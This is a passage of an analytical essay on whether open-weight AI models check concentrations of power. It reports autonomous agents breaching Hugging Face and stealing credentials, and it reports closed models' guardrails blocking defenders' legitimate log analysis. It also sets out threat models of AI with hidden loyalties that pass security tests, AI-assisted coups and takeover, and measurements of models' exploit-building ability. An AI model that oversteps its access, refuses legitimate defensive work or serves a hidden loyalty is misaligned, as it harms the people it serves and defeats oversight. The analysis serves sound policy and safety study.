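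According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger, lead author of *Democratising AI*, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Whether they do depends on how having a copy of a model helps people check the power of governments or companies. It could help in five plausible ways, some much more convincing than others.

### Privacy from the provider and the state

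Running a model on one's own machine removes the provider from the conversation, along with anyone who can compel, bribe or hack the provider. This protection doesn't depend on anybody's goodwill, so it is the most reliable of the five. But the police can still seize the machine or infect it with spyware.

It also protects only people who run the model themselves. Many users of open-weight models send their prompts to a company that hosts the model. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Those users have to trust the host, much as ChatGPT's users have to trust OpenAI.

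People who do run models locally give up some capability, so a dissident will rarely have both privacy and a near-frontier model. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed one on a widely used capability index. But the best model that fits on one server was ten points behind the top model, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points behind. Gladstein concedes that phone-sized models are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need.

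### Leaving a supplier, and making suppliers compete

Scientists who use closed models depend largely on one supplier. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) finds OpenAI's models in 95% of the papers that used closed models, so one decision by OpenAI about prices or access can affect a large share of the field's experiments. A laboratory that has stored a model's weights can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later.

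Open weights also make it easier to escape a price rise. In August, DeepSeek raised its models' output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level, the first such increase for an open model in Mozilla's records. Its customers could run the weights themselves or look for another company that hosts them, whereas customers of a closed model would have had to pay the higher price or switch to a different model.

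Using this freedom takes money and skill. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla, 27% named infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge with open models, the most common answer. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor tools. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, although open ones cost about a sixth as much to deploy. The OpenRouter figures are much better for open models, but they cover only that service's traffic.

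Customers who never leave can still benefit, because the possibility of losing them holds prices down. The lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, has fallen to about a sixtieth of what it was 45 months ago. Better chips and software explain some of that drop. The pressure from open models also varies over time. On 1 September, the top four models on the index were closed and the next four were open. By mid-October, according to Newsroom America, the top eight were all closed, with open models a few months behind. Open models will catch up again only if some company spends a great deal on training a model and then gives it away.

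Competition mostly restrains developers, by limiting what they can charge and what terms they can impose. It does little to restrain a government that can buy from all of them.

### Outside inspection

Anyone with the weights can test a model as often as they like, look at its internals, and publish what they find without the developer's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their own researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. Howard adds that the companies also know far more than the governments trying to regulate them.

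Most open models are only partly open to inspection. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. An outsider can show that a model's answers are slanted, but without that information may not be able to find out why.

A larger problem is that people usually want to inspect what a powerful actor is doing, and a model's weights don't show that. Someone who wants to know how a tax office picks people to investigate needs to see the model the office uses, its instructions and its records. Access to Kimi K3 helps only if the office uses it, and even then somebody has to force the office to disclose the instructions and records.

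### Answering AI with one's own AI

The best real-world case for this mechanism is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes autonomous agents that got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were OpenAI's and ran on closed models, including an unreleased one.

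The security team needed an AI model to read more than 17,000 logged events, including real attack commands, to work out what had happened. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safety guardrails blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. The job took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the team's systems.

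In this case a gatekeeper's rule blocked a legitimate user that was responding to an attack, and having a copy of another model solved the problem. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own servers and engineers, and few victims of hacking have those resources. A developer could also reduce the problem by vetting defenders in advance. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack, but says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

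### The same weights with unequal compute

Hugging Face had enough hardware to read the one set of logs it needed, but opposing a government may take far more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government and a civic group have the same model weights. The government can run a million copies at once, and the group can run a hundred. In a day, each copy can read 1,000 pages, answer 1,000 test questions or write 50 submissions to a public consultation.

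| Task (all numbers invented) | Civic group, 100 copies | Government, 1,000,000 copies | Does the group's check survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise ten staff in private | Needs 10 copies | Cannot listen in by running more copies | Yes |
| Ask the model 50,000 questions to look for political bias | Half a day | About 4 seconds | Yes |
| Read 3 million pages of government contracts | 30 days | About 4 minutes | Yes, unless it needs an answer sooner |
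| Win a consultation by volume | 5,000 submissions a day | 50 million submissions a day | No |

Private advice, testing and reading take a fixed amount of work, so once the group has enough copies to do them, the government's extra copies make no difference. But the group and the government compete in the consultation, so the ratio of their copies matters there, and the government has 10,000 for each one the group has.

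The government has the same advantage in surveillance. In a country of 50 million people, it could assign one copy to every 50 residents, while the group could follow only a hundred officials. That might still be useful, since a group checking a government has far fewer people to watch. Cybersecurity is partly a fixed job, because the group can search its own software for flaws, and partly a contest, because a million attacking copies need to find only one flaw that the group missed.

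Cheaper computing would help the group with the fixed jobs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If both sides could run ten times as many copies, the group would read the contracts in three days, but the government would still outnumber it 10,000 to one. Groups could change that ratio by pooling their computing, since 10,000 of them would match the government if they could agree on what to do. The consultation could also count each verified citizen only once, which would make the government's 50 million submissions worthless.

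A real government might also have a newer model than the group, an advantage the example leaves out. The group also needs someone to keep supplying the weights. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes an argument from earlier research that even the most open models do not allow meaningful participation while a few firms hold most of the capacity to train and run them.

### Which kind of ownership the advocates defend

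In announcing its report, Mozilla urges readers to "be owners, not renters" of their AI infrastructure, which means having the weights and, if they can afford it, the machines. Advocates of open weights mostly defend the first of the four senses of distributed ownership.

**Weights.** Howard, Gladstein and the letter's signatories all want people to be free to download models.

Contests of scale depend on compute, and the advocates' proposals for expanding access to it are modest. The signatories want policymakers to expand access for start-ups and researchers. Konwinski wants frontier-scale compute for his research commons, but admits that it will not match the budgets of the largest labs. Neither proposal would give a civic group anything close to a government's computing capacity.

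The letter's signatories expect competition to spread the benefits of AI, and want organisations that build on open models to "own that value". This would help businesses that build on these models. But the letter does not propose that the public own part of any AI company, so a worker whose job AI has replaced would have no claim on the profits.

Howard objects that a licensing board would be undemocratic, and he asks for broad consultation on how to respond to AI. But under his approach, the public would still have no vote on what a developer trains or releases.

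Some projects go further. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. This approach is a useful exception because the communities' ownership includes the right to refuse use of their recordings.

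*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that publishing weights does not determine who governs the data and compute behind them. It also criticises projects that pool compute but keep the trained model closed, because they have "redistributed effort without redistributing power".

### Copies for autocrats and criminals

If a dissident can download a model, so can the government she fears. This access gives China little, because it has strong models of its own. Amodei himself writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. Howard also expects rich or ruthless actors to train or steal models they can't download.

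This reply is weaker for a small autocracy that can buy servers but cannot train a frontier model. The release gives its secret police and its dissidents the same model at the same time, and the police can run many more copies. Advocates can answer that such a government could probably buy AI from a foreign supplier anyway, while dissidents could not safely do so. That is plausible, but it means the case for open weights in such countries depends on what AI the government and its dissidents could otherwise buy.

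Criminals are a harder problem for this argument, because most of them cannot train a model and a hosted service can close their accounts. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic published an analysis in September arguing that another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Howard answers that most people are not bad, so wide access puts far more talent into defence than into attack. But having more defenders helps only if defence is about as fast as attack. Thousands of programmers can find and fix a software flaw quickly. Amodei fears that in biology an attacker with a capable model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case.

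### A release that nobody can reverse

The letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model's weights once they are public, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Howard replies that restrictions can be irreversible too, because companies and officials will defend restrictions that give them power.

The history of encryption controls gives some support to the other side. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled those restrictions back. Kapoor and Narayanan present this as a warning against overreach, but it also shows that a government can undo a restriction, whereas nobody can recall a file once it is on thousands of computers.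 Howard's reply therefore holds only if AI concentrates power so much that courts and voters can no longer reverse a mistaken restriction.

A compromise would be to test models before release. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and the letter favours rigorous evaluation while opposing "premature restrictions". But whoever decided what counts as a pass in a mandatory test would gain control over which models could be released.

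### Who profits from open models

Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, so it gains when more people use them. The longer list of signatories also includes the chip makers AMD and Intel, the server makers Dell and Lenovo, and cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, signed too. Giving away weights makes compute relatively more valuable. The letter asks policymakers to widen access to compute, but it doesn't ask these companies to give up control of any. Gladstein, who is grateful for Nvidia's support, mentions that it has acquired Hugging Face, which gives the leading chip maker control of the main site for downloading open models.

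Anthropic, which did not sign the industry letter, had an interest as well. The Next Web quotes critics who say it stayed out because open weights compete with its business. Kai-Fu Lee, one of those who drew attention to its absence, founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, which has its own stake. Nearly everyone in the dispute stands to gain or lose money, so motives are a poor guide to who is right. They do help explain why the letter would defend downloading models and leave out shares and votes.

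### Dependence on Chinese models

Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten in August came from China. According to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face 942 million times by February 2026, twice as often as Meta's Llama models. Mozilla sees this as deliberate industrial policy, since a directive from China's State Council promotes open-weight releases to win users worldwide and reduce dependence on closed American platforms.

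This is less worrying for a copy that someone already has. A model running on a disconnected machine can't send data to Beijing, its user can test and retrain it, and nobody else can switch it off. That is why Hugging Face could rely on a Chinese model in an emergency. Testing could still miss a hidden bias or a planted weakness, so a hospital or an army would have to be more careful.

Future models are a bigger worry. If Chinese companies stop publishing their best weights, by choice or on Beijing's orders, people who depend on those releases will be left with models that steadily fall behind. It is odd for an argument about checking power to rely on companies under an autocratic government continuing to give their models away. Konwinski and the letter's signatories propose developing strong open models in the US, but someone would have to keep paying for them.

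### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think "non-proliferation" is a mistake. They use the term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open weights. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

Supporters of wide access argue that non-proliferation is hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training is getting cheaper. The ACLU adds that researchers at the leading companies publish papers and often change jobs, taking ideas with them. Non-proliferation also creates single points of failure. When everyone uses the same few models, one flaw exposes every user, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows machines in the 2000s. And if the weights leak, a society that relied on keeping them secret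 has few other defences.

Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose would help whether or not AI is widely shared. They include protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, setting up early-warning systems and helping defenders adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor put open releases in a separate group because these would help if AI remains controllable but could make things worse if it becomes an uncontrollable superintelligence. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, though a government that changes course can stop only future releases.

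In their 2026 essay, they estimate that restriction keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading for a few months at most. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A few months is long enough for a company to fix many software flaws, but much too short to develop a vaccine. For biology, they rely on obstacles that an attacker faces even with a good model, such as obtaining materials, equipment and practical skill. They would strengthen these by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Amodei fears attacks with widely available materials, which such screening might miss. How far resilience can replace restriction in biology depends largely on whether he is right.

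Resilience also needs a government that can pass laws, fund defences and coordinate many agencies, hospitals and small utilities. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not good at this, after decades of adding procedures and veto points. Restricting a handful of companies is easier, because the president can do it alone. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of this approach, since emergency declarations and executive orders bypass the processes that make restrictions on liberty democratically accountable.

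## Threat models and estimates of AI-assisted seizures of power

Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so researchers can't estimate the risk by counting past cases. They list the ways a small group could take control, identify the main obstacle to each, and judge how likely the group is to overcome it. Other people can check the reasoning about methods and obstacles, but the probabilities are mostly personal judgement.

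Both sides of the dispute over access rely on claims about AI-assisted seizures of power. Which side's fear deserves more weight depends partly on who is best placed to seize power and what would stop them.

### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and they identify three new risk factors.

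One threat is that a leader could replace soldiers, civil servants and workers with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. Davidson and colleagues worry most about armed forces, where a powerful head of state could push for autonomous weapons that put the leader's commands above the law. Loyal AI in the civil service would be dangerous even without such weapons, because it could help with surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents. After a coup, strikes would lose much of their force, since AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could also replace the people who had helped with the coup.

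AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the law while working for someone else. Such a system might pass every security test before deployment. Foreign governments and officials could plant a hidden loyalty, but Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest danger. A chief executive who had already replaced the staff with obedient AI could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and no other human would know. Compromising a few systems would be enough, because a company can derive a whole AI workforce from them.

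Access control most directly affects the remaining risk factor, exclusive access. If only a few senior people in a company or government can use AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, they can use it to increase their power until a coup becomes possible. The AI doesn't have to deceive anyone on their behalf, as long as nobody else has comparable AI. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing frontier systems with several parties.

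*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a post announcing the report, compares this danger with a takeover by AI itself. In both cases people build superhuman AI, which seizes power either for itself or for the small group that controls it. Getting AI to do what its operators want, a central goal of alignment research, would therefore prevent a takeover by AI but not one by the people who control it. The post also suggests that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

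### One route, from a company to a country

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes an automated military coup, in which someone gains control of enough military AI to take over a country. They could do this by hacking the systems, having them trained to put one official's orders above the law, or giving them hidden loyalties. The steps below describe a chief executive who uses hidden loyalties, and restricting access affects each step differently.

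1. The company automates its own research and pulls far ahead of its competitors. Keeping the weights secret and preventing distillation would make the lead last longer, which adds to the danger. But without good security, a foreign government could steal the model and attempt a coup of its own.

2. The chief executive acquires an AI workforce that answers to nobody else. Rules about access inside the company can prevent this if they bind the chief executive too. For example, the company could log every use of its strongest model and require several people to approve any change to its training. Rules that shut out everyone except the chief executive would make things worse.

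3. The AI workforce builds a hidden loyalty into the next model. Outside auditors may not find it if they can only send the model ordinary prompts, or if the company's AI is much more sophisticated than theirs. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI supplies the systems that advise a government council. The advice subtly favours Apex, but less advanced models can't detect the traces. Giving auditors deep access to the model would help, and the company could do that without publishing the weights.

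4. The armed forces adopt the model. 80,000 Hours hopes that they would be cautious, but thinks that competition or conflict between great powers could rush them. If the government has approved only one supplier, it has no independent system to fall back on. Strict limits on who can reach the military's copy would keep hackers out, but wouldn't remove a loyalty that was there when the model arrived.

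5. The systems seize the government on command. This might not take a large force, since a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other units not to intervene. The ability to revoke access could help either side. A company that can switch off its models remotely might stop a president's coup, but a chief executive might use the same switch to disable forces defending the government.

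6. The new ruler extends control from one country to the world. 80,000 Hours thinks there may be a long way to go at this point, because no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government. Other countries with strong AI could resist. Export controls that had kept them far behind would make that harder.

Restricting outsiders mostly helps a plotter who starts inside the company, while restricting the company's own leaders hinders that plotter. Keeping outsiders out becomes the main protection when the plotter starts outside the company and has to steal a model or hack into one.

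### The November 2026 estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published in Forethought's newsletter, estimates the probability of each of several routes to that outcome. Its author, who posts on the forum LessWrong as nonplus, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges.

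Most of the 23% involves a head of government. Routes that involve only company leaders account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company.

An autocrat already holds concentrated power at home, so the main obstacle to gaining more is the strength of other countries. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies is meant to preserve that obstacle. If nonplus is right, export controls at least target one of the largest dangers.

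The alliance between a head of government and a company is dangerous because each would otherwise be an obstacle to the other. nonplus rates the company-only routes fairly low, mainly because officials in the company's own government can notice that it is gaining too much power and have ways to stop it. A president who wants to seize power with AI needs a company to supply it, and the company can refuse. Once the two cooperate, it is up to courts, legislators, military officers and rival companies to stop them, and they can keep the best AI away from all of these groups.

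A policy that makes one of these two routes less likely may make the other more likely. To stay ahead of an autocracy, a democratic government might bring its leading AI developer into secret work and help the developer keep its models from everyone else. Nobody has measured how much this would change either risk, but if it lowered the chance of an autocracy winning by three percentage points and raised the chance of a takeover at home by the same amount, the total would stay at 23%.

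The threshold of 25 people also excludes some very bad outcomes, such as rule by a party with a thousand powerful members whom voters could not remove. Under the same assumptions, the chance of losing democracy is therefore at least 23%, and could be much higher.

### Whether a government could stop its leading company

The low figure for company leaders depends on whether a government would notice the danger in time and still be strong enough to act. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) gives reasons to doubt both.

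Ajeya Cotra observes that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already need it to find and patch flaws quickly enough. This is less worrying while the top few companies are within months of each other, because nobody has to rely on just one of them. But if AI enormously speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could turn into a vast gap in ability. Cotra imagines that people might then have to rely entirely on one company's model, such as Anthropic's Claude, for protection against that same model.

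The leading company could use this position to sell its AI to the police and the army, which would come to depend on a model that might be loyal to the company. Or it could keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. A government that had never seen that model would struggle to judge how powerful the company had become.

The gap may never get that large. 80,000 Hours points out that the feedback loop might stall and let competitors catch up, and that strong commercial competition would give ordinary customers better and better models. The government might also step in early. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, wrote that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch controlling which models companies release and what goals they train into them. That would protect the government from the company but give a head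 of government much of what the alliance route requires.

Cotra is interested in a rule requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. This would limit exclusive access and give a company a strong reason to make a model safe to sell, since otherwise it couldn't use the model itself. But the rule conflicts with giving a dangerous model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It also wouldn't give customers the company's hardware, so the company could still run far more copies than they could.

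Cotra also proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. A third party would have to verify compliance with both rules. Keeping several companies at the same level would be another safeguard, but Cotra points out that this is hard to arrange and that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe.

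### How one assumption changes the total

Suppose a company's leaders have to get through four steps to control the future. The table gives invented probabilities for each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. The probabilities in the middle column multiply to nonplus's 8%.

| Step | If the government usually stops them | If it stops them half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company gains a decisive lead | 80% | 80% |
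| Its leaders try to take control | 50% | 50% |
| Their government fails to stop them | 25% | 50% |
| They go on to control the future | 80% | 80% |
| All four happen | 8% | 16% |

Doubling the chance that the government fails doubles the estimate for company leaders to 16 percentage points, about level with the 15 points for all other routes combined. This raises nonplus's overall estimate from 23% to as much as 31%. The real increase would be a little smaller, because company leaders would sometimes seize power in cases where a head of government otherwise would have. So someone who takes Cotra's worry seriously could accept most of nonplus's reasoning and still disagree about which danger is greatest.

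The 23% rests on two assumptions that matter just as much, that superintelligence is developed this century and that people can then make it do what they intend. Someone who gives the first an 80% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first holds, would get 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9%. Raising the chance of solving alignment to 90% raises the result to about 17%. Better alignment makes a takeover by AI less likely, but it also makes obedient superintelligence, which a small group could control, more likely.

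Estimates like these are most useful for ranking routes and finding the obstacles that matter most. People who disagree about the total can still agree that it's important for a government to know what its leading company's best internal model can do. The estimates can also help people see which routes a policy would make easier or harder.

But these estimates can't establish that the risk is 23% rather than 5% or 50%, because there are no past cases to test them against. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours notes, but all of those democracies had human soldiers. Expert judgement about AI can also vary a lot with the question. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but gave the same chance of automating all human occupations only by 2116. Even a reliable estimate of the total risk would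 not settle whether access should be wider or narrower, because that depends on how much each policy would change each probability, which is a mostly unanswered question.

### Losing influence without a coup

In all these routes, somebody ends up in control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), which warned that elections could lose their influence, argues that people could also lose control without anyone planning it.

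The paper starts from two reasons why governments and economies serve people fairly well. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that governments and companies need people for their labour and spending. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70%. A government that neglects its citizens' health and education therefore gets less productive workers and less tax revenue, regardless of how people vote.

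AI could gradually erode this dependence. Companies replace workers with AI, and competitors that keep humans in charge fall behind. Less of the economy's income goes to wages, so households have less to spend and the government gets more of its revenue from taxes on AI profits. The government then has less reason to care what citizens want. AI companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics.

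People might not notice until late. The economy could grow quickly, and people could live comfortably on investments or a basic income while losing their say in what the economy produces. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, described a version in which the US still holds elections and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. *Gradual Disempowerment* also considers a more extreme outcome, in which AI systems make most of the important decisions and no human group is really in charge.

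Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many of their governments give citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that democratic institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less. Norway's example is weaker evidence about AI, because Norway still needs people to run its courts, army and civil service.

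*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is questionable because workers who are losing their jobs can still vote and strike, and they might force governments to slow automation while they still have some leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* is pessimistic about this because the pressures in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another. It also concedes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

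Wide access to AI would do little to solve this problem and could even make it arrive sooner. Companies can replace staff with open-weight models just as they can with closed ones, and cheaper models let more companies do so. Giving a laid-off accountant a copy of the model doesn't restore her salary or make the government need her taxes again. Shares in AI companies or a tax on their profits could replace some of her income, but if the state pays her, she depends on it more than it depends on her. Voters who want lasting protection would therefore do best to secure it while the government still needs their work.

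## Measurements of what restricting access achieves

Nobody can measure how much an access rule changes the chance of a coup, but researchers can measure how long a restricted capability stays out of general reach and how much more harm people would do if they had it during that time. If either is close to zero, a gatekeeper gains little by keeping a model closed. The evidence on time is fairly good, but the evidence on harm is thinner and comes mostly from tests of models rather than studies of people using them.

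### The lag between closed and open models

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this from the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to put models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight release, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

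Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, scored 337. Closed developers had that level of ability to themselves for 64 days, from when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached it until Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had already scored 368, and nobody knows yet how long that lead will last.

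Several earlier releases were two to six months behind when they came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. Amazon Ergo, which became the best American open model on 1 December, was 175 days behind. A customer who refuses to use Chinese models therefore waits about three months longer.

Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. His figures measure how long the public waits for a downloadable copy, and they understate how long a company's own staff have had exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues worry about that exclusive access.

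Other measurements give longer lags. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the gap over several months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Mozilla used data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies a method like Raschka's to a different Artificial Analysis index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own tests, found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro than it reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind are open models* separates public benchmarks from private ones.

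| Measurement | Lag of open models |
| --- | --- |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | 3.4 months, and between 2.2 and 9.8 months across releases |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
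| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread comes from timing, since a measurement made just after a strong open release gives a shorter lag. The choice of test matters at least as much. CAISI gave GLM-5.2, the leading open model of June 2026, the same tests as two closed models from Anthropic:

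| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
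| Turning a known browser flaw into an attack (ExploitBench, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

The first two rows show almost no lag because their tests are too easy to separate strong models. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. An index that weights easy tests heavily will understate how far open models lag. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* makes the related argument that a single fixed set of benchmarks becomes misleading over several years.

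Public test questions can also end up in training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself and that had not leaked into training data.

The longer estimates from private tests are probably the better guide for a gatekeeper, because someone misusing a model usually faces a problem that isn't in any public test. But the lag in general ability is only a rough guide to the lag in the particular ability the gatekeeper is worried about.

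### The lag in hacking

Governments have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones more carefully for hacking than for any other dangerous ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from beginner level to work for someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as closed models released four months before it.

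The second was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. To take it over, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

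AISI also warned that this narrowing did not show whether open models would match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. In July, open models had not matched it. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The best closed models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious result, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

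GLM-5.3 came much closer. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack a system) in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived within about five months of its announcement.

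Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, since it sells closed models and had restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. But an outside estimate is similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) scored GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's broader index of hacking tests and found a lag of six to seven months. Five to seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag in hacking, though it rests on very few models.

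### Who can run the open models

People can use a published model only if they have hardware that can run it. Kimi K3 fills a server of eight data-centre processors, but GLM-5.3, the open model with the most worrying hacking skills, is far smaller. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of Kimi K3's. At one byte per parameter, the precision at which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, the weights would take up about 320 gigabytes. That is too much for a home computer, but one modern AI server can hold it easily.

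Nobody needs to buy the server either. CAISI rented cloud machines with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and running a private copy would cost a different amount, but the need for hardware clearly won't stop an organised criminal group.

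People who need to keep everything on their own computer wait longer for frontier capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. So a dissident with one good computer may be about a year behind, compared with a few months for a company with a server.

Hardware matters much more to someone who wants to run many copies of a model. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to sites in the US and about 10% to sites in China. The five largest American owners hold an almost identical share, 71%, which includes chips they keep abroad. Paid access is also concentrated, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell most of it.

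Publishing weights doesn't spread the chips, so governments and large cloud companies keep their advantage in work on a huge scale, such as surveillance.

### What a novice gains in the laboratory

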